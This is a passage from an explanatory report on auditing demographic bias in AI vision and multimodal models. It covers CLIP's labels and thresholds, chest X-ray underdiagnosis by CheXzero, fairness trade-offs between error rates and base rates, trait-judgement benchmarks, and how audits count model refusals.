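The list may also explain why white people received the most crime-related labels in OpenAI's test. On FairFace, CLIP classified race correctly for 58.3% of white people and 91.3% of everyone else. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* summarizes research showing that CLIP tends to apply the plain label "person" to white and male faces, and to specify race or gender for others. OpenAI's list didn't include "person", so CLIP may have lacked a well-fitting alternative to "criminal" for white faces. Adding "person" and comparing the groups' rates again would test this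 explanation.

### Thresholds on the probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues also gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress with a list of 300 occupations, and recorded every label whose probability was above a threshold. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. If all 300 occupations fitted equally well, each would get 0.33%, so the lower threshold can include labels that score only slightly above an even split.

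Lowering the threshold also closed some gaps. With a second list of labels, taken from the output of commercial image services, CLIP applied "executive" only to men at a threshold of 4%, but to both men and women at 0.5%.

When the list has only two names, the threshold is easy to see. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) subtracted each photograph's similarity to "female" descriptions from its similarity to "male" ones, and counted a result above 0 as "male". They tested three versions of CLIP on 11,299 photographs from the Adience dataset, first with whole faces and then with only the eyes. The table gives the most accurate version's results in percent.

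| Photograph | Threshold | Men right | Women right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 0 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 95.5 |
| Eyes only | 0 | 98.8 | 54.9 | 75.6 |
| Eyes only | Adjusted | 82.5 | 87.6 | 85.3 |

The researchers set the adjusted threshold using labelled photographs kept separate from the test. It turned a 44-point gap in men's favour into a 5-point gap in women's favour. An auditor who saw only the original labels could easily have concluded that CLIP is almost unable to recognize women from their eyes. Halving the resolution made little difference, so low resolution did not explain the original gap.

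Buolamwini and Gebru found that 86.2% of the people in the Adience dataset had lighter skin. The overall figures could therefore hide a large gap for darker-skinned women.

### Larger training sets

OpenAI's 2021 results describe one early model, but researchers have since trained other versions of CLIP on public data, so auditors can compare models trained on different amounts of it. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested models trained on 400 million and 2 billion captioned images from the LAION collections. The test used portraits from the Chicago Face Database and labels that included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". With the larger training set, the share of black women whose top label was "criminal" rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. For black men, the average probability of that label rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

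These results also depend on the list. The average probability of "human being" fell by about half, from 0.186 to 0.094. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of "criminal" may have risen partly because "human being" fitted the portraits less well.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 14 models. In the larger models, the probability of being labelled "criminal" rose by 65% for black men and 69% for Latino men with the bigger training set. In the smaller models, both probabilities fell. In its headline announcing the study, the Mozilla Foundation (2024) wrote that larger training sets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, omitting the decrease in smaller models.

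Such associations can come directly from the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) explains that CLIP will to some extent learn to associate men with crime if its training images of men often come with text about crime. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on more data reproduce subtler human biases about faces.

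Even a mark drawn on a photograph can change how CLIP labels the person in it. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023), researchers drew a circle around a person in an ordinary picture and gave CLIP four choices: woman, man, missing person and suspected murderer. The circle made "missing person" and "suspected murderer" more probable. The researchers suspect that the training data included missing-person notices and police footage in which people were circled.

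### Guessing gender and treating people equally

CLIP classified gender in FairFace images with nearly equal accuracy across groups, from 95.3% for white women to 98.3% for Indian women. But it gave non-human labels to 14.4% of images of black people and none of East Asians. A fairness benchmark based only on gender classification would have given CLIP a high score despite this disparity.

Some benchmarks nevertheless treat guessing people's age, gender and race as a test of fairness. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 multimodal models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces. In its "Bias and Fairness" category, models score well by guessing these traits correctly. Elobaid objects that this ignores how accuracy varies between groups.

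The objection is sound for pooled scores. If darker-skinned women are a quarter of the people in a test, a model that mislabels 20% of them and nobody else has the same 95% accuracy as a model that mislabels 5% of every group.

Another problem is that FaceXBench counts an output as wrong if its scoring software can't find one of the four options in it. A model that refuses to guess someone's race therefore gets a lower "Bias and Fairness" score than one that guesses correctly.

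Testing these guesses can still be worthwhile. A wrong guess about someone's gender can be hurtful, and it can do further harm if a product acts on it. A shop that uses a camera to check customers' ages needs to estimate age. The results can also reveal gaps if the auditor breaks them down by group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Elobaid's test relies heavily on guesses about age, gender, skin tone and country, but it reports the results by group and adds other tasks, such as face verification.

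The two kinds of test can give very different results. Gemma 3n guessed gender correctly for 99.2% of women and 98.3% of men in one dataset, but its accuracy at matching faces in another, reported in the previous section, varied by nearly 18 percentage points between groups. The different photographs may explain some of this contrast.

Training a model to guess equally well across groups is also hard. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) examined a method that adjusts CLIP to perform more evenly across groups. When guessing gender on FairFace, the version trained to balance both age and race did no better across age groups than versions not trained to balance age.

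The answer options affect these scores, much as the list of names affects CLIP's labels. Narayan and colleagues had the model LLaVA-OneVision choose people's age bands from four options. It was right 88% of the time when the researchers picked the wrong options at random, and 53% when they picked bands close to the right one. The oldest band has neighbours on only one side, so its wrong options may be further away and easier to rule out. An auditor comparing age groups would have to make the options equally difficult for each group.

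Whether a gap in accuracy matters also depends on how the estimate is used. In Elobaid's test, Qwen 2.5 Omni estimated age to within five years for 60.8% of people aged 18 to 29, but for only 8.3% of those aged 70 or over. Its most common answer for the older group was 60. Underestimating age this way would be a serious error in a system that estimates medical risk, but it wouldn't affect a check on whether someone is old enough to buy alcohol.

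## Missed diagnoses by models that read chest X-rays

A model that reads chest X-rays also sorts a single image into a category, but its mistakes can affect a patient's treatment. A sick person whom the model labels healthy may wait longer for care, while a healthy person whom it labels ill may have an unnecessary examination. As in face recognition, the two errors have different costs, so an audit needs a rate for each:

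- False negative rate (FNR) = ill people labelled healthy ÷ all ill people
- False positive rate (FPR) = healthy people labelled ill ÷ all healthy people

Doctors more often quote sensitivity, which is 1 − FNR, and specificity, which is 1 − FPR.

### CheXzero and its threshold

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited CheXzero, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays. Its developers trained CLIP further on X-rays from a Boston hospital, paired with the radiologists' reports rather than diagnosis labels. To check for pneumonia, CheXzero measures how well the image fits "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

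The audit used five public datasets:

| Dataset | Location | Images | Patients | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | 61,927 | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 223,458 | 64,925 | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | 67,590 | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 5,323 | 5,323 | No |

Yang and colleagues set a threshold for all groups together, using separate validation images. They chose the value that maximizes Youden's J:

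J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This gives the two error rates equal weight, although the paper argues that missing an illness is worse than raising a false alarm. A hospital that agreed would choose a lower threshold, and the UK police test showed how much the gaps between groups can change with the threshold.

### Who the model wrongly labels healthy

On MIMIC, the audit focused on the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. A patient is underdiagnosed if they are ill but receive this label. CheXzero underdiagnosed women, people aged 18 to 40 and Black patients at higher rates, and Black women at a higher rate still. Among women, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80.

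The groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis (healthy people labelled ill). CheXzero therefore seems biased towards labelling people in these groups healthy, rather than making more errors of every kind. Using the same threshold for every group produces this pattern when one group's scores are higher overall, as in the hypothetical system in the first section.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared 13 image encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers, using the same threshold for all groups. The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity.

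The group sizes that Yang and colleagues report for MIMIC match those of the full dataset, so their test probably included images that CheXzero was trained on. But they found similar gaps on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr, and with a second model, KAD.

Among 48 findings in PadChest that CheXzero detected reasonably well, 31 had false negative rates that differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men. For 45 of the findings, the gap between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was more than 20 points.

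The largest individual gaps are less reliable. The biggest gap between the sexes, for multiple nodules, was 24.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed this finding. If half were of women, sampling error alone would be nearly 12 points in either direction, so the published interval looks far too narrow. The largest of 48 gaps also tends to be one that chance has inflated.

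### The comparison with radiologists

Three radiologists read the 666 images in CheXpert's test set, and Yang and colleagues compared their errors with CheXzero's. Overall, the model matched or outperformed the radiologists on the three conditions the paper highlights. Its area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.917 to 0.938. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

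The model's gaps in false negative rate between groups were nevertheless much larger than the radiologists' for all three conditions. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest, the paper compares the model's gap between white men and Black women with the radiologists' gap and gives a P value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶.

A P value that small is a poor guide to how many patients support the result. If the test set has the same make-up as CheXpert as a whole, about 15 of its 666 images show Black women, and fewer show Black women with the condition. One more missed diagnosis would then raise their FNR by at least 7 percentage points. The P value probably comes from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are random redraws of the same images. Drawing more resamples would shrink the P value without adding patients.

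Averaging three radiologists' results also reduces some chance differences that remain in a single model's results. The comparison is better supported for sex and age, because the paper reports the same pattern on VinDr, which is eight times larger. VinDr has no race labels, so it can't be used to check the result for Black women.

The audit also tested whether CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray contains information about the patient's sex, age and race. A simple classifier trained on that representation identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Radiologists could barely do better than guessing on race. CheXzero could use this information to treat groups differently, but the test doesn't show that it does so when making a diagnosis.

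### When the correct answer is an opinion

A diagnosis is a judgement, and doctors may make it less accurately for some groups than for others. When an audit checks a model's answers against doctors' diagnoses, those inaccuracies affect which answers count as errors. Auditors of face recognition have a similar problem with race labels, but whether two photographs show the same person is a fact, even if someone has filed one under the wrong name.

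Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had earlier found much the same gaps as the CheXzero audit. They trained conventional classifiers on the MIMIC, CheXpert and NIH datasets, and found more underdiagnosis among women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. On NIH, men and people over 80 had the highest rates instead, but the over-80 rate came from only 37 images.

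The labels in these datasets come from software that reads radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may contain doctors' biases and warn that a model could amplify them. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, reply that biased labels also undermine the test.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill. Doctors diagnose every ill patient in group A but miss 50 in group B and record them as healthy. One model detects 80% of ill people in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. A second model does the same in group A, but in group B it also misses all 50 patients the doctors missed.

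| Results for group B | FNR by the records | FPR by the records | True FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 14.1% | 20% |
| Second model | 20% | 9.4% | 40% |

In group A, both models have an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%. An auditor who trusted the records would conclude that the fair model overdiagnoses group B and that the biased model treats the groups almost equally. The fair model gets a worse result because it correctly flags 40 of the patients the doctors missed.

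Real labels can be wrong in other ways. In a comparison with radiologists, CheXpert's labelling software had an F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) as low as 0.76 for "no finding". *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes how a patient who was never tested for a disease can appear in the data as not having it. If one group has less access to testing, its members will look healthier in the data than they are.

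Random label errors can also create a gap. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites research that found that chest X-ray labels were noisiest for the oldest patients. Label noise raises a model's measured error in such a group even if its real performance there is no worse.

Radiologists read the images in CheXpert's test set, so its labels don't depend on the labelling software. But the three radiologists in the comparison came from the same panel of eight that annotated the set. If the panel's members tend to miss the same findings in one demographic group, the comparison will understate the radiologists' own gap.

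*Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* advises against comparing error rates when the recorded outcome may be biased. Following this advice would rule out most audits of diagnosis. It is more practical to have specialists relabel a sample from every group, or to check diagnoses against later scans. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy for systematic underdiagnosis, and perhaps the only one.

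### When one group is ill more often

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 10% of people are ill, and in the other, 20% are.

| | 10% ill | 20% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
| Positive results that are right | 80 of 170 (47%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |
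| Negative results that are wrong | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |

The error rates are identical, but a positive result is more reliable in the second group and a negative result in the first. A doctor who wants a positive result to mean the same for every patient will not consider this model fair, even though an auditor who compares error rates will.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these quantities. The share of positive results that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV), and p is the share of people who are ill:

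FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ, unless the model makes no false positives. In the example, lowering the second group's PPV to 47% while keeping its sensitivity at 80% would require an FPR of 22.5%, which means wrongly flagging another 100 healthy people.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. The developer replied that high-risk predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable predictions had to have unequal error rates.

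Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They consider three conditions:

1. Calibration: in each group, 30% of people with a score of 30% are ill, and so on for every score.
2. Ill people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Healthy people have the same average score in both groups.

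All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of illness. To see why, suppose the average score is x for ill people and y for healthy people in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its share of ill people, p:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

This rearranges to p ÷ (1 − p) = y ÷ (1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless the data come close to one of these two cases.

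Part of the age gap in X-ray audits may arise because illness is less common among younger patients. Bernhardt and colleagues report that "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40 in CheXpert, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of younger women. A calibrated model that can infer a patient's age from the image will tend to give younger people lower scores for illness. If the same threshold is used for all ages, the model will miss a larger share of ill patients and wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy ones among the young than among the old. Both audits found this pattern.

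The 2021 audit also shows the conflict in real data. The models gave a "no finding" label to a larger share of ill women than ill men, but among patients who received that label, a smaller share of women than men were ill. The same reversal appeared between young and old patients.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable, because belonging to a healthier group doesn't help a patient whose illness the model misses. This argument is strong when the model decides who sees a doctor first. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) suggests that equally reliable predictions may be the better aim when doctors have little time and may start to ignore alerts.

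### Why face audits can often ignore base rates

In face verification, the equivalent of the illness rate is the share of comparisons that involve two different people. An auditor sets this share when choosing the pairs, and it affects neither the false match rate (FMR) nor the false non-match rate (FNMR). At a passport gate, almost all travellers in every demographic group carry their own passports, so an acceptance is nearly always correct for each group. The operator can therefore concentrate on the two error rates.

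Base rates also affect how likely a match is to be correct. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a police search finds an enrolled person 99% of the time and returns a stranger 5% of the time when the person isn't enrolled. If half of the searches in one group are for enrolled people, 95% of that group's matches are correct. If only a tenth of the searches in the other group are for enrolled people, 69% of its matches are correct. An investigator who trusted every match equally would be wrong more often about the second group, even though the software has the same error rates for both.

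### Separate thresholds in medicine

Separate thresholds are more practical in medicine than at a passport gate, which usually can't adjust its threshold to the traveller. A hospital has the patient's age and sex on file, and often their race. Some evidence supports using separate thresholds. In *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, giving women and men their own thresholds reduced the gap in error rates by 57%, 44% and 13% in three models, without retraining them. Bernhardt and colleagues also list threshold adjustment as one way to correct gaps caused by differences in how common a disease is.

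Separate thresholds can also make sense when treatment affects groups differently. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) counts each false positive as t ÷ (1 − t) of a true positive, where t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If treating a healthy person does a ninth as much harm as treating an ill person does good, t is 10%. If the treatment is riskier for frail patients, so that the harm is a quarter of the benefit, their threshold should be 20%. This approach is meant to produce the best decision for each patient, and it may leave error rates unequal between groups.

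The same reasoning can count against separate thresholds. If scores are calibrated and treatment has the same effects in both groups, two patients with a 15% risk should get the same care. Thresholds that equalize the false negative rate could mean treating one and sending the other home.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also object that setting one threshold per group usually can't equalize both false positive and false negative rates across groups. It can do so only where the groups' curves of sensitivity against false positive rate cross. Elsewhere, equalizing both rates requires deliberately adding random errors to the better-served group's results. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) also warns that enforcing equal error rates can make a model worse for everyone.

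Setting a threshold for every combination of two sexes, five age bands and four racial groups would also require 40 thresholds. Measuring an FNR of about 20% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 ill patients per combination, so a hospital would need about 10,000 patients with the same disease. Using race adds a difficulty because people may describe their race differently at different times. If doctors underreport illness in one group, a threshold tuned to their records will preserve their mistakes.

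*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* built separate models for Black and white patients. Calibration improved and the gap in PPV narrowed, but sensitivity and false positives shifted between the groups, as expected from Chouldechova's equation.

A hospital can also keep one threshold for every group and choose it to protect the group with the most missed illness, much as NIST advises operators to set thresholds for the group with the most false positives. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for rare findings on chest X-rays in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, with one threshold per finding. On 78,946 MIMIC images, the overall false negative rate (FNR) for rare findings fell from 86.6% to 74.1%, and the FNR of the worst-off racial group from 94.5% to 88.0%. The model's scores stayed the same, but it reported 19.3 rare findings per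 100 X-rays instead of 6.4, so doctors would have about three times as many to check.

Separate thresholds seem easiest to justify for age and sex, where the records are reliable and treatment effects may differ between groups. The case is weaker for race, because the categories are less stable and the ground truth is less certain.

### Models that answer in text

Newer medical models write an answer instead of returning a score, so a hospital that sees only the text can't adjust the threshold. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions about 6,048 X-rays from the NIH dataset. They balanced the questions so that every combination of sex and age band had the same mix of seven findings, and half the correct answers were "yes". This keeps differences in disease rates between groups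 from affecting the comparison.

There was no significant gap by sex or age after correcting for the number of comparisons. The test could reliably detect gaps of about 5 percentage points, so this result is some evidence that the gaps in CheXzero don't extend to these models. But the NIH data don't record race, and several of the models performed too poorly for the lack of a significant gap to mean much. The table shows four of the models and leaves out the fifth, which answered "no" to nearly every question.

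| Model | Overall accuracy | Collapsed lungs detected | AUC for collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 37.7% | 0.795 |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67.1% | 0.841 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% | 0.586 |

HuatuoGPT and Qwen missed all 432 collapsed lungs, so their false negative rate (FNR) was 100% in every demographic group and the gap between groups was zero. They also missed all 432 in a second dataset where radiologists had outlined each collapse by hand. Their written explanations were fluent and confident, and often described the lungs as fully expanded.

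The AUCs are calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to "yes" and "no". Kale and Bajwa conclude that these two models contain information about the collapse but have a threshold that always produces "no". That information is weak, though. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of only about 56% for Qwen and 60% for HuatuoGPT.

The wording of the question changed HuatuoGPT's threshold for reporting other findings. With the standard question, it detected 0.2% of lung nodules. When asked for a one-word answer, it detected 79.2%, but false positives rose by about as much. An audit that measured only the false negative rate would have recorded a large improvement.

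A model may answer some questions correctly without using the X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma answered 54.7% of questions about female patients correctly, and its answers never changed when the researchers swapped the image. A version that responded to the image scored 59.4%. A small accuracy gap between groups could therefore come from how well a model guesses from the question alone.

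*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* changed only the patient's stated race and sex, so group differences in diagnosis or disease rates couldn't affect the results. It gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, eight versions of each of 286 radiology cases. With a basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it differed significantly in none. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts. This design measures how a patient's stated race or sex affects a model's answers, but it can't show whether the model reads Black patients' X-rays less accurately.

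## Open questions and refusals

Most of the tests described so far have a correct answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person or whether a lung has collapsed. But people also ask multimodal models what someone in a photograph is like, and a photograph can't show whether a stranger is honest. Without a correct answer there is no error rate, so auditors compare a model's answers about different groups. They must also decide how to count refusals.

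### One hundred personality traits

In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) introduced GRAS, a benchmark named after gender, race, age and skin tone. They gave five open models 5,010 photographs of faces and asked whether each person had a particular trait. Of the photographs, 3,570 came from FairFace, with equal numbers for each of two sexes, seven racial categories and five age bands. The other 1,440 were split equally among the ten shades of the Monk skin tone scale.

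The 100 traits were the 50 most positive and 50 most negative on a list that English speakers had rated. The list excluded traits that a photograph can show, such as "happy". The question about each trait was worded in five ways, including "Does the person look honest?" and "Can this person be described as honest?" Each model answered about 2.5 million questions in total.

The researchers did not collect written answers. They read the probability that the model's next word would be "Yes", and tested whether the average probability differed between groups. A trait counts as biased by gender, for example, if at least one of the five wordings gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. The score averages the number of biased traits over the four attributes:

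GRAS Bias Score = (traits biased by gender + by race + by age + by skin tone) ÷ 4

The score runs from 0, which the paper treats as unbiased, to 100. The best model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 98, and the worst, Phi-4, scored 100.

These scores don't show how large the differences are. With 1,785 photographs of each sex, a gap of about 0.07 standard deviations is enough for a p-value of 0.05. If the probability of "Yes" had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across photographs, a gap of 0.7 points would count as bias, even if the model would answer "no" every time. The large sample makes this significance test easy to fail, whereas the small sample in the UK police test made significance testing easy to pass.

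A model that treated all groups alike would not score 0 either. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and five independent tests would have a 23% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). The five wordings are related, so the tests are not independent, and such a model would probably score between 5 and 23.

### Which groups get the negative traits

Malik and colleagues also report how often "Yes" was more probable than average for each group. In all five models, this was true of Middle Eastern people for at least 88% of the negative traits. In four models, it was true of people with the three darkest skin tones for at least 82% of the negative traits. In the fifth, BLIP-2, the figure for the darkest skin tone was only 10%.

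The results do not change steadily from light to dark skin. People with the palest skin tone were above average for at most 16% of positive traits in any model. In PaliGemma 2, Black people were above average for 86% of positive traits and 26% of negative ones, but the three darkest skin tones were above average for 82% to 98% of negative traits.

The race and skin tone results come from different photographs, which may explain some of this conflict. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not control for facial expression. If people in one group smile more in their photographs, a model may rate them as friendlier because of the smile.

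### Asking the same question differently

The five wordings produced significantly different probabilities of "Yes", and Malik and colleagues conclude that a bias test should never rely on a single wording. That result alone doesn't show that the gap between groups changes with the wording, because a new wording could make "Yes" more probable for everyone, much as it can shift the hidden threshold in a face matching question.

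The paper's results for women and men are better evidence. According to the paper, a group counts as above average for a trait if it is above average under at least one wording. With equal numbers of women and men, one sex must be above average under each wording, so the two percentages should add up to at least 100. Their sum never exceeds 100, so the table seems to count only traits for which a group was above average under all five wordings. For the remaining traits, the sex with the higher probability must have changed with the wording.

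The next table shows the percentage of traits in each category. The "varies" columns are inferred in this way.

| Model | GRAS score | Positive, women higher | Positive, men higher | Positive, varies | Negative, women higher | Negative, men higher | Negative, varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.00 | 54 | 22 | 24 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 98.25 | 68 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 86 | 14 |
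| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.00 | 54 | 26 | 20 | 6 | 62 | 32 |
| BLIP-2 | 99.75 | 4 | 30 | 66 | 0 | 72 | 28 |
| Phi-4 | 100.00 | 44 | 34 | 22 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

The link between men and negative traits mostly holds across different wordings. The results for positive traits are less stable. For two-thirds of them, the sex that BLIP-2 linked more strongly to the trait depended on the wording. An auditor who used a single wording could not have told which results depended on it.

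### Comparing free answers between models

In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) examined six models' written answers on 19 topics. Five topics were demographic groups, and the rest were brands, technologies and political or social issues. For each topic, they generated ten images and wrote ten questions. The questions about people included "Describe this person" and "What kind of personality might this person have?" Each model answered every question about every image ten times.

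Another language model then grouped answers that meant the same thing, and each case received a score:

Suspicion = confidence × divergence

Confidence is high when a model's ten answers agree, and divergence is high when those answers differ from the other five models' answers. Suppose a model always describes a person as untrustworthy, while 20% of the other models' answers do so and 80% describe only the person's clothes. The model's confidence is 1 and its divergence is 0.78, so its suspicion score is 0.78. The researchers flagged scores of 0.6 or more for human review.

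Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bias that most models share. If all six models labeled a person untrustworthy, the divergence between them would be zero and the method would flag nothing.

Of 11,400 cases, 142 were flagged, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of them. LLaVA-NeXT accounted for 84 of the 142. In one case, its answers linked a Black person's facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities. InternVL2's answer to a question about the positive qualities of a Black person in an image included the caveat that a picture can't show personality. On the demographic topics, LLaVA-NeXT was flagged in 17% of cases where the question invited a judgement of character, and in 3% where the question was about appearance or setting.

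The suspicion score compares models with one another rather than comparing demographic groups. Its average was between 0.30 and 0.32 for all five groups, but the models may still have described those groups differently. To find out, an auditor would have to compare a single model's answers about different groups, as the study does for refusals.

### Refusal rates by group

Four of the six models refused no more than 2.2% of questions about any group. The other two refused far more often, as the percentages in the next table show.

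| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.8 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7 | 54.4 | 60.5 | 49.1 | 58.3 |

Both models refused questions about Asian people most often, and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest refusal rates was just over 15 percentage points in each. The range of 0 to 65% in the paper's summary spans different models.

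Each rate is based on 1,000 answers but only ten images. If the refusal rate typically varied by 20 points between images, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 15 points could partly reflect which images were used. Liao and colleagues report that the gaps persisted with ten real photographs per group from FairFace, but they don't publish those rates.

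Three kinds of response counted as refusals: an empty answer, an explicit refusal, and a general warning against judging by appearance that left the question unanswered. Warnings were the most common kind in Qwen2-VL, and explicit refusals were the most common in Phi-3.5-Vision.

Whether a refusal harms anyone depends on the question. If a blind user asks for a description of a friend's photograph, refusing fails the user. If an employer asks about a job applicant's personality, refusing is probably the best response, and the groups that the model does judge are worse off. The gaps appeared with both kinds of question, so the same model may serve Asian people worse on the first kind and protect them more on the second.

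### How audits count non-answers

Face recognition has a category similar to refusal, called failure to enrol, which covers people for whom the system can't make a usable template. The cause is usually the photograph, for example because the software can't find a face in it, and an operator can often take another. A multimodal model's refusal also depends on the question, the developer's policy and chance, so the same photographs may get a refusal once and an answer the next time.

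Auditors count non-answers in different ways. The National Physical Laboratory recorded "no match" when the police software could not process a photograph. Elobaid counts non-answers as wrong, but they occurred only in audio tasks, so they didn't affect the face matching results.

Öztürk and colleagues appear to have left out comparisons that had no valid score. On IJB-C, these made up up to 2,800 of the 10,000 comparisons, depending on the model, which is more than all the comparisons within the African, East Asian and South Asian groups combined (2,170). The researchers don't report how many were missing from each group, or whether one unreadable rating was enough to exclude a comparison between two sets of photographs.

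In GRAS, a model that was about to refuse would give "Yes" a low probability, so the benchmark scores a refusal much like a "no". If a model often refused to discuss a group, it would appear to assign that group fewer traits, both positive and negative.

### One model, three error rates

In a hypothetical test, a model answers all 1,000 genuine pairs from group A and makes 50 errors, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 5%. Of group B's 1,000 genuine pairs, it refuses 150 and makes 34 errors on the other 850. If the auditor drops the refusals, B's FNMR is 34 ÷ 850, or 4%, slightly lower than A's. If the auditor counts the refusals as errors, B's rate is (34 + 150) ÷ 1,000, or 18.4%, nearly four times A's.

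The same model also receives 1,000 impostor pairs from each group. It answers all the pairs from group A and wrongly matches 36. It refuses 150 of the pairs from group B, answers the other 850 and wrongly matches 34 of those.

| Treatment of refusals | FNMR, A | FNMR, B | FMR, A | FMR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Counted as "no match" | 5.0% | 18.4% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
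| Counted as errors | 5.0% | 18.4% | 3.6% | 18.4% |

The last two rows agree on genuine pairs. On impostor pairs, counting a refusal as "no match" scores it as a correct rejection. This lowers the false match rate (FMR) and here makes B's rate look lower than A's.

The best way to score a refusal depends on what happens after it. A phone that gets no answer stays locked, so "no match" describes the result correctly. At a border gate, a refusal might send the traveller to an officer, which causes a delay but not a wrong decision. Counting refusals as errors makes sense when the user needed an answer.

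Dropping refusals is the riskiest choice, because a model may refuse the pairs it would have got wrong. If the model had answered B's 150 refused genuine pairs, its FNMR for B would have been between 3.4% and 18.4%. Only 16 mistakes among those pairs would have brought B level with A. An auditor should therefore publish each group's refusal rates for genuine and impostor pairs separately, alongside the error rates.

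Repeating the question can show whether refusals are random or caused by the photographs. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of refusal, only 0.3% of pairs would still have no answer after three attempts. If most of the 150 refusals remained, something about those photographs would be causing them.

### Policies on naming people

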